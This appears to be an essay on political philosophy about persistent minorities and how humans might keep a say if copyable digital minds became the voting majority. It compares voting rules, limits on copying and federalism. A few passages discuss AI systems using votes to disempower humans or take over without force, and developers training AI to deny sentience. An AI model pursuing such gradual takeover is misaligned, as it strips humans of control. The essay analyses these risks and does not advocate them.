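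Protest works by sympathy too. The police in Londonderry overpowered the marchers on 5 October 1968, but viewers in Britain saw the film, and the British government put pressure on the regional government. Protest could still work this way after automation, because sympathy depends only on whether the majority minds seeing people hurt. A digital majority that cared about humans might respond to a peaceful march more readily than unionists did.

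### Judges, allies and places to go

Courts have a mixed record. The legal ban on religious discrimination did little for Catholics in Northern Ireland. In New Caledonia, the courts upheld the restricted electoral roll and forced France to hold the overdue election of 2026, which the independence side had wanted. Courts could still protect humans if the judges were independent and the majority obeyed them. Humans would not need to be economically useful to win a case, but they might need to be useful, or at least respected, for anyone to carry out the judgment.

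In both places the local majority answered to a larger state. London could suspend a parliament that unionists always controlled, and Paris could keep French citizens off New Caledonia's roll. Outside help can be unreliable, since Paris also tried to reverse its policy. The FLNKS was still seeking such help in November 2026, when it endorsed the left-wing politician Jean-Luc Mélenchon for the French presidency, as Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *Le FLNKS soutient Jean-Luc Mélenchon et prépare sa réorganisation* (2026) reported. Humans outvoted by a digital majority in only one country could likewise appeal to human governments elsewhere, but they would have no one outside to appeal to if every powerful country had a digital majority.

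The Kanaks have self-governing regions where they are the majority, which Catholics in Northern Ireland mostly lacked. New Caledonia's three provinces have wide powers, and two of them, the North and the Loyalty Islands, have Kanak majorities. Together these two elect 22 of the 54 members of Congress. Humans could keep similar regions if the digital majority agreed to respect their borders. Living apart might even be easier for humans, since digital minds can take part in a country's life from a data centre in the desert. But the regions would need electricity, and whoever supplied it could have power over them.

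Threatening to leave works only if the majority would be worse off without the people who left. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes and skills has to take emigration seriously. A government that got its revenue from digital workers might not object if humans left, and might welcome the chance to use their land.

### A minority that can wait

The two sides in these conflicts were alike in ways that humans and digital minds would not be. Catholics and Protestants shared hospitals, fell in love with each other, and were equally vulnerable to bombs. Digital minds with backup copies would have less to fear from a riot, but would still depend on power stations and chip factories that a riot could damage.

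Human minorities can also grow. In Northern Ireland's 2021 census, 45.7 percent of people were Catholic or from a Catholic background, and 43.5 percent were Protestant or from another Christian background. The following year Sinn Féin, a nationalist party, won the most seats in the regional assembly for the first time. This shift took a century of births, deaths and migration, and by then a peace agreement had already given nationalists a share of power. Humans outvoted by minds that can copy themselves could not expect population change to make them a majority.

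## Is a majority fair if its members can be copied?

The puzzle of persistent minorities assumes that the elections they lose are fair. The seventy in the divided town did not arrange to be a majority, but someone could create a digital majority by copying its members. Humans who lost to it would then have a complaint about the election itself, separate from any complaint about always losing.

Bostrom and Shulman argue that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Without regulation, they warn, whatever reproduces fastest in the short run will override the values of existing governments and voters.

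### A majority made to order

Suppose a town of 1,000 human voters gives digital minds the vote on the same terms as everyone else, although none lives there yet. The town plans a vote on a bypass, which 600 people want and 400 oppose. The opponents pay a company for 201 copies of a digital mind that dislikes roads. The copies register, and the bypass loses by 601 votes to 600. Each copy votes sincerely, and nobody has bribed a voter or stuffed a ballot box.

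If a copy costs $1,000 to make and run until polling day, the opponents have bought their majority for $201,000, or about $500 for each human opponent. The supporters can win the vote back with two copies of their own, and the opponents can then buy two more. The race ends when one side runs out of money. If the opponents can spend $10 million and the supporters $5 million, the bypass loses by 10,400 to 5,600. Humans then cast only about 6 percent of the votes, so the original 1,000 people's views on the road hardly affect the result.

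*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a rule of "one AI instance, one vote" would give most political power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. Humans would lose influence, and so would digital minds that didn't want to copy themselves, because each would still have only one vote.

The opponents could still win if some of their copies disagreed with them. If one copy in five came to favour the bypass, the opponents would need 334 copies instead of 201, and if two in five did, they would need 1,001. Letting copies think for themselves therefore increases the number needed for a majority. It stops the opponents from buying a majority only if the copies end up no more than 50% likely to agree with them.

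Winning a vote by copying supporters differs from bribery, because a bribed voter votes for the money and not for what she thinks best. It also differs from stuffing a ballot box. An official can throw away fake ballots because no voter cast them. But if the copies are digital minds, they will have to live with the town's laws, some of which may decide whether anyone can switch them off. Throwing away their ballots would silence residents who had done nothing wrong. The victory can be unfair even though each copy has a good claim to vote.

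### Births and newcomers

Ordinary births also change majorities, and people usually accept the result. Catholics eventually became the largest group in Northern Ireland, and it would have been unfair to give their children half a vote each. Parents often pass on their religion and politics, and some have surely hoped that their children would strengthen their side. But to win through births, the opponents of the bypass would need 200 couples to have about one extra child each, raise the children for 18 years, and hope that they all grew up to oppose it too. The supporters would probably have had children meanwhile as well.

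Copying is faster, cheaper and more predictable than human reproduction. These differences of degree can still justify different rules. Bostrom and Shulman think freedom of reproduction would have to be adapted for beings with a superhuman capacity to reproduce, just as campaign finance laws may restrict the free speech of billionaires and corporations.

The opponents could instead invite 201 people who hate roads to move to the town. This is closer to copying because it is quick and they can choose whom to invite. French officials hoped immigration would have a similar effect in New Caledonia. But immigrants usually leave a home and a vote behind, while copying increases the total number of voters in the world. Immigrants also had their own opinions before anyone invited them.

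These comparisons suggest that a digital majority could arise fairly. Suppose digital minds have offspring because they want them, the offspring are free to form their own opinions, and the digital population grows slowly enough for everyone to see the change coming and argue about it. Humans who lost their majority this way would have little more reason to object than Protestants in Northern Ireland had. If they then lost every vote, they would be a persistent minority in the ordinary sense.

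Many cases would fall between this one and the 201 copies. A company might make a billion workers for profit, who tend to agree with one another, without considering elections. Nobody would have cheated, but the country's politics would depend on which model of worker had sold best.

### How many voters is one mind?

Any rule about copies has to define what counts as one voter. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, describes a mind that he calls a fission-fusion monster. On Monday it is one individual. On Tuesday it splits into a thousand copies, which do various jobs and merge on Wednesday into one individual who remembers everything they did. On Thursday it splits into a thousand again, but 200 of these copies live separately from then on.

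If officials counted copies, this mind would have one vote in an election on Monday and 1,000 in an election on Tuesday. On Thursday the right number might be 1,000, or 201 if 800 of the copies were about to merge into one. Officials could not tell in advance which copies would merge, and some of the copies might not know either. A registrar could offer a separate vote to any copy that promised never to merge, but that is a large commitment to require for a vote on a local matter such as a bypass.

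In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that copyable minds undermine an assumption behind all of democratic theory. "One person, one vote" presupposes that people are separate, easy to count and the same from one election to the next. This does not hold for an AI system that can duplicate itself at will, merge with its copies or other systems, and restore itself from an old backup. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that there is a clear answer to how many persons such a system contains, and they leave open how many votes it should have.

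Speed causes a similar difficulty. Suppose one digital mind runs ten copies of itself, while another runs a single copy ten times as fast. Bostrom and Shulman think that two runs of a program involve twice as much experience as one, and that a mind's subjective time is proportional to its speed. The two minds would then have the same amount of experience in a year, but counting copies would give the first ten votes and the second one. Counting experience instead would let anyone who could afford faster hardware buy more votes.

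How copies should be counted also depends on what votes are for. People vote partly to express a judgement and partly to protect their interests. A thousand identical copies that have read the same reports have only one judgement between them, and repeating it gives the town no new information about the road, so it makes sense to count it once. But if the town is voting on whether to delete the copies, a thousand lives may be at stake, and counting them once makes much less sense.

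Officials might give each copy its own vote once the copies had become different enough from one another. A company could easily get round a general test of difference, for instance by giving each copy its own taste in music. A test of political difference would be worse, because officials who required copies to disagree would be deciding part of the vote's result.

### Who belongs in the electorate?

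A country also has to decide whether digital minds belong in its electorate. Most democratic theorists favour one of two principles for deciding who belongs. The all-affected principle includes everyone whose interests a decision affects, and the all-subjected principle includes everyone whom the law binds.

Both principles need a further condition to give sensible results for machines. A law about junk mail affects how well a spam filter works, but nobody thinks the filter should vote. Supporters of the all-affected principle can reply that only beings with experiences have interests that count politically. That condition would include a conscious computer, along with children and many animals. If they instead required autonomy, the ability to form and revise plans for one's own life, they would exclude young children and most animals but include any AI system with that ability.

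Under the all-subjected principle, who should have a vote depends largely on what it takes for the law to bind someone. If being a legal person is enough, the legislature decides who qualifies, since it can grant legal personhood to a river and deny it to a machine. The American bans on AI personhood would then help determine who was entitled to elect the legislators who passed them, which seems circular. A stricter version also requires the ability to follow the law and to recognise its authority as legitimate. That takes moral reasoning, and it is uncertain whether machines will ever be capable of it.

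It seems reasonable to require that voters have something at stake and can make political judgements. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, however, would not require voters to have experiences. They follow the philosopher John Rawls, for whom a person is someone with a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue an idea of a good life. They argue that a machine could have both capacities without feeling anything, although they think no present system has them. They also object to testing would-be citizens for consciousness, partly because humans could not prove their own to everyone's satisfaction.

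None of these conditions depends on where a mind came from. Bostrom and Shulman suggest the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came to exist. If a digital mind qualifies for a vote, an exact copy should too. The usual principles of inclusion therefore support the 201 copies' claims to a vote, but provide no protection against whoever ordered the copies.

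### Keeping the vote for humans

The simplest way to prevent manufactured majorities is to give digital minds no vote. The town then approves its bypass by 600 to 400, no matter how many copies the opponents buy.

In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, a speech in the Vatican on 30 October, Pope Leo XIV (2026) warned against granting AI systems rights or legal personhood. He said machines are tools that feel neither joy nor pain, and that treating them as persons could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who heard the speech in person, fully endorsed it in *Report from the Vatican* (2026).

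The point about responsibility fits the town well, since 400 people bought the result and should answer for it. But Leo was describing systems he believes have no experiences. If the copies have none, they are not digital minds as usually understood, and most people would see no reason to let them vote. His argument is weaker against a machine that did feel joy and pain.

Giving digital minds the vote could also affect safety. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that giving AI systems more freedoms might speed up gradual disempowerment or make a coordinated takeover much easier, because the systems would start with more power. Votes could add to that power, and a billion loyal voters might not need force to take over. But the paper also notes that digital minds with more freedoms might have less reason to deceive people or seize power, since they could pursue their goals openly.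 The research on civil wars gives some support to the second possibility, because ethnic groups shut out of government were more likely to rebel. Votes would most reassure digital minds that expected to win something with them, but humans would also lose the most from those votes.

### A voiceless majority

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* uses Emma, an imaginary AI with a mind like a human adult's, to show how exclusion could harm an AI. Laws and economic arrangements shape her life, but she cannot vote, own property or freely enter contracts. Her developer occasionally promotes her welfare when it is profitable. The paper calls her exclusion wrongful disenfranchisement, because rational agents like her have a significant interest in having a say in the arrangements that affect them. Emma also cannot rely on a human original to vote for her, since her developer built her from the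 brain scans of thousands of people.

In the country with a million humans and more than a billion digital minds, excluding minds like Emma would leave about 99.9 percent of the population without a vote. Nearly every complaint that humans could make as a persistent minority would apply with more force to the excluded minds, who would lack even the public recognition that comes with casting a losing vote. If digital minds are the moral equals of humans, it is hard to accept their exclusion while objecting to a digital majority that always wins.

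Denying digital minds the vote might not keep the problem small, as a defender of exclusion could claim it would. It would remove the incentive to make them to win elections, but companies would still make them to do work, and might make even more because workers without votes would be easier to exploit. Even if these workers did not complain, they might not be content. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that developers have an incentive to train AI systems to prefer servitude or deny that they are sentient, whatever the truth.

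People may also have to decide whether to grant a system full rights without knowing whether it is a person. Schwitzgebel argues that withholding full rights would then risk doing terrible wrongs to persons, while granting them would risk sacrificing real human interests for nothing. He imagines a system that has a 15 percent chance of being a person and costs $10 a month to run. Deleting it to pay for a film subscription, he writes, would be comparable to letting someone nearby die if a dice roll came up 1.

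A compromise would be to give 15 percent of a vote to each digital system that might be a person. Schwitzgebel finds this unsatisfactory because it would make the systems second-class citizens if they were persons, and could still do great damage if they were not. A billion systems would have 150 million votes in total, against a million cast by humans.

One way to avoid having to disenfranchise digital minds is not to create any AI system whose moral status is unclear. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026, which Howells-Whitaker and Lazar quote, goes further and opposes designing systems that would deserve personhood. But Schwitzgebel, who helped develop the narrower policy, concedes that it could block very valuable advances and would need an unlikely degree of cooperation among companies and governments.

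### Full votes and limits on copying

A country could instead give every digital mind a full vote and limit how many anyone can make. The opponents of the bypass would then need a licence to make their 201 copies, and the town could refuse it. No existing mind would lose its vote, and a mind that is never made has no grounds for complaint. Bostrom and Shulman think a society would need limits on reproduction anyway, to keep a basic income affordable and to stop firms and states from creating minds whose lives would go badly.

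The limits could slow growth without stopping it. If each digital mind could make one copy every 18 years, a population of 1,000 would take about 180 years to pass a million, compared with ten years if it doubled annually.

Enforcement would be intrusive, however. A digital mind could run on any suitable computer, so Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society would need to be able to monitor privately owned machines. They suggest a digital inspector that would search a computer, report whether it found a crime and then discard its memory of the search.

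Some people would make copies illegally, and officials would have to decide what to do with copies that had broken no law themselves. If the copies could vote, the people who made them would benefit from the crime. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might reduce this incentive by limiting the copies' political power, even if they had the same moral status as other minds. This would deter someone who wanted votes, but a company that wanted cheap labour might be happy with workers who had fewer rights.

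A licensing system would also give great power to whoever ran it. In the divided town, the seventy could license copies only of people who thought like them. Unionists in Northern Ireland changed the voting system to their own advantage, and a majority that could choose its future voters would be even harder to vote out. A safer rule would give every voter the same allowance of copies. Groups that used their full allowance would still outgrow groups that did not, just as groups that have more children outgrow those that have fewer.

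### One vote shared by all copies

Another possibility is to fix the total number of votes. Everyone starts with one vote, and anyone who copies herself must share her vote with the copy. If one opponent of the bypass made 201 emulations of herself, she and they would each hold 1/202 of a vote, and the bypass would still win by 600 to 400. As long as copies began with the opinions of their originals, the balance would change only when someone changed her mind.

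Bostrom and Shulman give this idea some support, suggesting that related copies may share some rights and responsibilities because they could be more alike than one person is at distant times in her life. Sharing a vote suits the copies that Schwitzgebel's imaginary mind makes on Tuesday, because by Wednesday they will be one individual again. Sharing would be much harder on the 200 that leave for good. As Schwitzgebel points out, they would have to accept almost no representation or merge with the others, which might be like dying. If a family of copies shared one vote, each member would have less than a millionth of it after 20 doublings.

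The rule would also let people weaken the votes of political opponents who are emulations by copying them. Someone who stole an opponent's data and ran 999 copies of her would reduce her vote to a thousandth of its original weight.

Minds with no ancestor on the electoral roll pose a further problem. If each new design began with a full vote, the opponents of the bypass could order 201 slightly different designs instead of 201 copies and still win by 601 to 600. If new designs began with no vote, Emma would never have one.

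A country that applied the rule to everyone would make human parents share their votes with their children. Few people would accept that, and anyone who exempts humans has to explain why only a digital mind's vote should depend on its ancestry. The obvious explanation is that copying is much easier than raising a child. That is a good reason to restrict copying, but it is less clear why it should give a copy that already exists a smaller say.

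### Waiting periods and quotas

Human children usually wait about 18 years to vote, although laws affect them from birth. A similar wait for digital minds would give copies time to become different from one another. It would also make votes more expensive to buy, because the buyer would have to keep the copies running for years. And it would stop anyone from creating voters for a question already on the ballot.

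A population that doubled every year would soon become a majority of voters despite the wait, or despite a rule like New Caledonia's ten-year residence requirement. It is also unclear whether to count the wait in calendar time or in the mind's own time. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a human would experience 18 years in less than a week. If it had to wait 18 calendar years, it would spend 18,000 years of its own time under laws it had no say in. Counting calendar time would also let a copy reach voting age with almost no new experience, if its maker kept it switched off until the month before an election.

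A quota would cap the combined share of votes that digital minds could cast. In the town, a 10 percent cap would limit the opponents' copies to 111 votes, and the bypass would win 600 to 511. Under any cap below half, digital minds could not outvote humans who all voted the same way.

If humans reserved a fixed quota of votes for themselves, each digital vote would count for less as the digital population grew. If a million humans held two-thirds of the votes, a billion digital minds would share the equivalent of 500,000 votes, or one for every 2,000 of them. Rival factions of digital minds would still have a reason to multiply, because the fastest-growing faction would take most of the digital quota. And if humans voted together, the digital minds would be a persistent minority in votes despite being nearly the whole population. Some people might still defend unequal votes as protection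 for outnumbered humans, but that argument is separate from the one about copying.

### Equal votes

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar hold that machines that became persons would be entitled to full political enfranchisement, and that making life more complicated would not justify denying them this status. They note that people have often denied others equal standing by claiming that they were not rational enough. Schwitzgebel calls giving the vote to large numbers of AI systems of uncertain status "a head-first leap into risk". Public opinion might prevent it anyway, if Caviola and Saad's respondents were right to expect limited support for giving AI systems civil rights.

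Humans and machines could have equal standing without having identical rules. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject simply extending human rights and duties to machines, because people worked these out for beings that live in one body, die and depend on one another. They ask whether humans and artificial persons should share a constitution or live under separate ones and relate to each other as different peoples do. They also ask whether a human could choose to join the machines' system.

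If humans and machines voted in separate electorates, nobody could win a human election by making copies. But the two groups would still need fair terms for whatever they shared, and Rawls thought fair cooperation depends partly on people being roughly equal in power and needing each other. Machines that could multiply freely might not need humans, and then little except their own sense of justice would hold them to fair terms.

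### Agreeing before the copies exist

In *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, Bales and Gabriel (2026) expect that disputes about AI consciousness could be deep and hard to resolve. They argue that public deliberation could still produce policies that people support for different reasons, or compromises that give every side something.

A ban on creating minds in order to win a vote looks like a rule that people could support whether or not they think the 201 copies have inner lives. Someone who thinks the copies are empty programs will regard them as fake voters, and someone who thinks they have rich inner lives will object to creating people in order to use their votes. However, the ban would not cover a company that made a billion like-minded workers purely for profit.

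Limits on copying would be easiest to agree on before any such minds existed, when they would restrict only the people and companies that wanted to make copies. Afterwards the copies would have interests of their own, and perhaps votes. If the 600 supporters of the bypass proposed a limit on copying after losing, and the 201 copies sided with the people who had paid for them, the proposal would fail by 601 votes to 600.

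## Which voting rules could give outnumbered humans a share of decisions?

If limits on copying failed, or the digital population outgrew the human one slowly and fairly, humans could still keep some influence through the voting rules. Several alternatives to majority rule let a small group win occasionally while treating every voter alike, and others give a particular group powers that other voters lack. Levinson (2012), in *Rights and Votes*, distinguishes giving a vulnerable group more voting power from giving it rights that rule out certain outcomes. A right to worship would stop a digital majority from closing churches, but it would give humans no say in where to build a road.

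### Seats for a small group

Cumulative voting, which Guinier favoured, fills several seats at once. Each voter has as many votes as there are seats and may give them all to one candidate. *The Millian Thoughts of Lani Guinier* describes a community that is 80 percent white and 20 percent Black, elects five legislators and votes along racial lines. If nobody can give a candidate more than one vote, white voters fill all five seats. Suppose the community has 1,000 voters and adopts cumulative voting. Its 200 Black voters can give one candidate 1,000 votes. The 800 white voters have 4,000 votes, enough to give five candidates only 800 each, so they cannot take every seat.

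The same reasoning gives a general threshold. Suppose n voters are filling S seats, and m of them form a united minority. Together they can give one candidate mS votes. To keep her out, the majority must put S candidates ahead of her, which takes more than S × mS votes, and it has only (n − m)S. The minority is therefore sure of a seat if n − m < mS, or equivalently if m/n, its share of the voters, exceeds 1/(S + 1). To be sure of a seat, a group with 10 percent of the voters needs an assembly of at least ten, because the majority could force a tie if there were only nine seats. A group with 1 percent needs an assembly of 100, and a single voter among a million needs an assembly of a million.

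Cumulative voting would not have helped Black candidates for the countywide offices in Phillips County, because the threshold is half the votes when there is only one seat. It also requires a minority to coordinate its votes. If a group with 10 percent of the voters divides its votes between two candidates for a ten-seat assembly, it may elect neither.

A minority can also win with less than the threshold if the majority is badly organised. Chilton County, Alabama, adopted cumulative voting in 1988 to settle a voting rights lawsuit. Its county commission had seven seats, so the threshold was 12.5 percent. Black residents were only a little over a tenth of the population, but a Black candidate, Bobby Agee, won a seat at the first election. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008) cites experiments and studies of real elections as further evidence that cumulative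 voting helps minorities. Humans should not count on a digital majority being disorganised, though, because a billion copies of a few digital minds could probably divide their votes among their candidates almost perfectly.

Guinier argued that Black members of local councils could win seats and still be outvoted inside the assembly. Similarly, one human among ten legislators can make speeches and ask awkward questions but still lose every vote by nine to one.

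### Saving votes for one decision

Storable votes, which the economist Alessandra Casella proposed in 2005, apply a similar idea to the decisions themselves. Each voter gets a stock of votes to divide among a series of yes-or-no questions, and the side with more votes wins each one. Suppose 10 humans and 90 digital minds disagree on all ten questions they have to settle, and everyone has ten votes. If the digital minds spread their 900 votes evenly, they cast 90 on each question. The humans can put all 100 of their votes on one question, win it by 100 to 90 and lose the other nine.

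A majority that foresees this can easily prevent it. If the digital minds know which question the humans have chosen, they can move 11 votes to it from the other questions and win by 101 to 100. The humans then have no votes left and lose all ten questions.

The humans therefore have to keep their choice secret. To be sure of winning all ten questions, the digital minds would need 101 votes on each, or 1,010 in total. They have 900, which is enough to secure at most eight. If the humans pick a question at random, they have at least a 20 percent chance of winning it, whatever the digital minds do. At 20 percent, they would win one decision in 50 on average, while a proportional share would be five.

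Game theorists call this kind of contest a Colonel Blotto game, after an imaginary officer who must divide his soldiers among several battlefields. In *Democracy for Polarized Committees*, Casella, Laslier and Macé (2017) studied a version in which each voter decides where to cast her own votes. They proved that a minority can expect to win sometimes if its members concentrate their votes enough on randomly chosen questions, unless the majority outnumbers it by a factor greater than the number of questions. A majority that large can win every question by spreading its votes evenly. The threshold is nearly the same as for cumulative voting, with questions in place of seats. A minority of 1 percent would need about a hundred questions.

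Casella, Laslier and Macé also tested the rule on students at Columbia University, who distributed coloured balls among four urns and earned money for each urn in which their colour had a majority. Players in the minority quickly understood that they should concentrate their balls unpredictably. They won 25 percent of the urns when their group was half the size of the majority, and 33 percent when it was two-thirds the size. However, these minorities were large, and their opponents were fellow students who thought no faster than they did.

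Storable votes work best when the two groups care about different things. In an example from Casella and colleagues, 55 people want to pass three proposals and 45 want to stop them. Passing the third proposal is worth one unit of benefit to each of the 55, and stopping it is worth three units to each of the 45. Majority rule passes it, although stopping it would bring 135 units instead of 55. With storable votes, the 45 can save their votes for that proposal, and the 55 have little reason to spend many votes on it. *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) estimated the effect of giving voters one extra vote to add to the contest they cared about most. A minority with especially strong preferences would have a 15 to 30 percent chance of winning at least one contest, and when it did, total welfare would probably rise.

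Humans might find it hard to get this benefit while staying unpredictable. If the digital majority knows that humans care most about clean air, it can spend its extra votes on that question. Humans could mislead it by sometimes spending their votes on questions they care less about, but then some of their few victories would be on those questions.

### Keeping a record of who lost

In *Perpetual Voting*, Lackner (2020) proposed a family of voting rules that take past decisions into account, mostly by giving more weight to people who have been losing. He imagines five friends who have dinner together every week. Three always want French food and two always want Indian, so under majority rule they would eat French food every time. Lackner thinks they should eat French food 60 percent of the time and Indian food 40 percent.

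Under Perpetual Consensus, one of his rules, each friend starts with one point and gains another after every dinner. The choice whose supporters hold the most points wins, and those supporters lose a total of five points, the number of people in the group. French food wins the first week by three points to two. Its supporters lose five points and gain three, which leaves them with one between them, while the other two friends have four between them. Indian food therefore wins the second week. Over five weeks the friends eat French, Indian, French, Indian and French food, and then the cycle repeats.

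With 10 humans and 90 digital minds, the humans would win one question in ten, and their first win would come on the fifth or sixth vote. They would not have to hide anything or plan ahead, and the majority could not stop them by guarding particular questions. This procedure applies Guinier's principle of taking turns.

Later work extends the idea to people whose opinions change. Teh (2026), in *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting*, uses a standard that entitles a group to its share of the voters multiplied by the number of decisions on which it agrees, rounded down. If a group agrees on all of ten decisions, it is entitled to one if it makes up a tenth of the voters, but to none if it makes up a hundredth, because 0.1 rounds down to zero. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends similar standards to voters who rank the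 options.

With 10 humans and 90 digital minds, proportionality lowers the number of satisfied votes over ten decisions from 900 to 820, or by about 9 percent. Teh proves that the loss can be much larger. Suppose 100 voters face 100 decisions, and ten of them always agree while the other 90 each want something different. Choosing the most popular option every time satisfies 1,000 votes. Under proportionality, the ten get ten decisions and each other voter gets one, which satisfies only 190 votes. A weaker standard, which guarantees each large enough group one win, hardly reduces the total when decisions greatly outnumber voters.

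Perpetual voting also has practical problems. It treats every decision as equally important, so the digital majority could let humans win minor votes, such as those about park benches, and still win the important ones. Under Lackner's rule, though, unanimous decisions don't affect later results, so nobody can use up the humans' turn on a question that nobody disputes. Voters could cheat by opposing a proposal that they like but expect to pass anyway, because losing would give them more weight in later votes. The rule also requires a record of how each person voted, which is hard to combine with a secret ballot. Lackner doubts that fairness to every voter is always desirable in high-stakes politics, where some people hold extreme and harmful opinions.

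People also have to take part in the votes. A human who is at lunch during a 43-minute debate might miss the vote as well. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes artificial delegates to make up for absent voters, though humans outvoted by machines might have mixed feelings about letting another machine vote for them.

### Drawing a ballot at random

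Lottery voting is simpler. Everyone casts a ballot, and an official draws one at random to decide the question. The philosopher Ben Saunders defended this method in 2010, and *A(nother) democratic case for federalism* (Da Silva 2024) notes that Abizadeh has supported it too. On average, each group wins in proportion to its numbers, and no majority can predict a fair draw, even if it thinks much faster than humans.

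A lottery gives no guarantee over a short period. Humans with a tenth of the ballots would have a 35 percent chance of losing ten decisions in a row. In the imaginary century of 2,000 votes, in which digital voters outnumber humans by about a thousand to one, humans would win about two votes on average and have a 15 percent chance of winning none. In Lackner's computer simulations, most of his rules did better than a random one.

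A lottery also gives a turn to people with dangerous opinions. If one voter in 200 wanted to ban a religion and the country held 20 votes a year on such matters, the ban would probably pass within a decade or so. Constitutional rights could prevent that, but not every foolish decision. The lottery would encourage copying too, because each extra copy would raise a faction's chance of winning, whereas under majority rule extra copies help a faction only if they change which side has more votes.

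*Abizadeh on Majoritarianism* (2021), a critical commentary on Abizadeh's work, objects that random selection is not democratic at all, because perhaps only one person gets to say what she wants. Under lottery voting, everyone states a preference, but only one ballot has any effect. Many people would find that an odd way to govern themselves, even if each had an equal chance of casting that ballot.

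All of these rules give a small group a small share. The table is for a group that always votes together in a country that settles 20 questions a year. The middle column applies to cumulative votes, and to storable votes if the majority spreads its votes evenly. The last column applies to perpetual voting and, on average, to lotteries.

| Humans' share of the voters | Seats or questions needed for one victory | Time between victories if humans win in proportion |
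|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 6 months |
| 1% | 100 | 5 years |
| About 1 in 1,050 (a million humans, over a billion digital minds) | 1,049 | 52 years |
| 1 in a million | 1,000,000 | 50,000 years |

Any of these rules could make a real difference to people's lives if humans were 10 percent of voters, but none would if humans were one in a million. In that case, humans could have a noticeable share of decisions only under rules that treated them differently from other voters.

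### Weighted votes and reserved seats

When two blocs always disagree, giving each human more votes cannot give humans a share of the decisions, because the bloc with more votes wins every question. With eight votes each, the 10 humans would lose all ten questions by 90 to 80, and with ten votes each, they would win all ten by 100 to 90.

Extra votes help the humans more when the digital minds disagree with one another. With one vote each, the 10 humans need 41 of the 90 digital minds on their side to win. If each human has three votes, they need only 31. The digital minds could rightly object that each human's opinion would then count three times as much as each of theirs.

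Reserved seats guarantee a group some members of the assembly, however small the group is. If humans were only one in a million of the population, they could still have a representative without an assembly of a million seats. These representatives, like the winners of a cumulative election, could lose every vote unless humans held enough seats to control the assembly. Some countries, such as Lebanon, go further and divide government posts among ethnic or religious groups. Casella and colleagues consider such arrangements heavy-handed, hard to enforce and badly suited to changing societies.

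Either method requires officials to decide who is human. They can easily classify a person or a data centre, but an emulation that remembers being born and voting in human elections for forty years is harder to classify. Storable votes and lotteries avoid the problem because they do not sort voters into groups.

### What a veto can and cannot do

Under a mutual veto, neither group can change the law without the other's consent. This protection does not depend on a group's size, so humans would have as strong a veto if they were one in a million voters as if they were one in ten.

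Suppose 20 proposals come up in a year. The digital majority wants ten that humans oppose, and humans want the other ten, which the majority opposes. Under majority rule, the first ten pass, the other ten fail, and humans lose all 20 votes. With a veto, humans can block the first ten and so get their way on half the proposals, but their own ten still fail, so they can't get anything built, repealed or paid for. If the two groups disagreed about everything, as Casella and colleagues point out, vetoes would bring all voting to a standstill.

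A veto can still help humans get something new if the majority needs their consent. If digital minds badly wanted data centres on the Moon, humans might agree in return for a slower parliamentary schedule. Guinier valued supermajority rules partly for this kind of bargaining power. But humans could also abuse that power by demanding large concessions before consenting to something that did them no harm.

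A veto protects the laws in force when it begins. A veto introduced on the day digital minds got the vote would protect laws that humans had written when digital minds were property, while one introduced a century later might protect laws written almost entirely by the digital majority.

Supermajority rules can protect a minority without naming it, but they work badly for very small minorities. To let 1 percent of voters block a law, a country would have to require more than 99 percent support, but then any other 1 percent could block laws too. America's first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, required the votes of nine of the 13 states for most legislation, so five small states could stop a measure that most Americans wanted. In a country with a billion digital minds, a rule strict enough to protect a million humans would give the same power to anyone who could make a million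 copies of a digital mind.

### Letting humans govern some things alone

Federalism gives humans a way to make decisions as well as block them. A federal constitution gives regional governments the final say over certain subjects. If humans were the majority in one region, they could decide about its schools, roads and opening hours by ordinary majority vote, even if they were one in a million nationally. They would still be outvoted on matters the regions shared, such as defence or use of the Moon.

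Abizadeh argues that democratic equality sometimes requires federalism, though many people see it as a departure from democracy, perhaps a justified one, because it stops the national majority from getting its way. On his account, French Canadians would lack the power of numbers if they always lost in national institutions. Moving some decisions to Quebec gives French speakers there that power over some of the things that matter most to them.

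Ingham and Kolodny's objections to the power of numbers count against this version of the argument. Da Silva reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the power of numbers. He argues that anyone who thinks people should have some influence over the decisions that affect or bind them has reason to worry about a group that always loses. He thinks federalism is often the best remedy and prefers it to devolution, under which a national parliament lends powers to a region and can quickly take them back, as London did when it suspended the Northern Irish parliament in 1972.

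According to Da Silva, Abizadeh thinks federalism is most likely to work when the minority lives in one area, the society has only one lasting division, and nobody has informal power over other people's political preferences. Humans could probably meet the condition about territory, but the one about informal power is more worrying. If humans spent their days with digital companions, teachers and newsreaders, the digital majority might shape what they wanted, and self-government would then give humans less control than it seemed to.

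Self-rule can also create new minorities. *Abizadeh on Majoritarianism* gives the example of English speakers inside a new French-speaking region. Digital minds living in a human region could likewise be outvoted on everything. The regional majority may also mistreat them. In *A New Progressive Federalism*, Gerken defends local power as a way for American minorities and dissenters to govern, but admits that people once used states' rights to defend slavery and racial segregation. Human regions that kept digital minds as property would use self-rule for much the same purpose.

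### Would this be minority rule?

A digital voter might object that all of these arrangements let a few people overrule many. In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt argue more generally that a democracy must protect individual liberties and the democratic process itself from majorities, but that parties that win the most votes should govern and legislative majorities should be able to pass ordinary laws. In Thailand in 2023, a coalition with 312 of the 500 elected seats could not choose the prime minister because 250 senators appointed by the military also voted. Levitsky and Ziblatt also criticise the filibuster in the US Senate, which lets a minority block ordinary bills.

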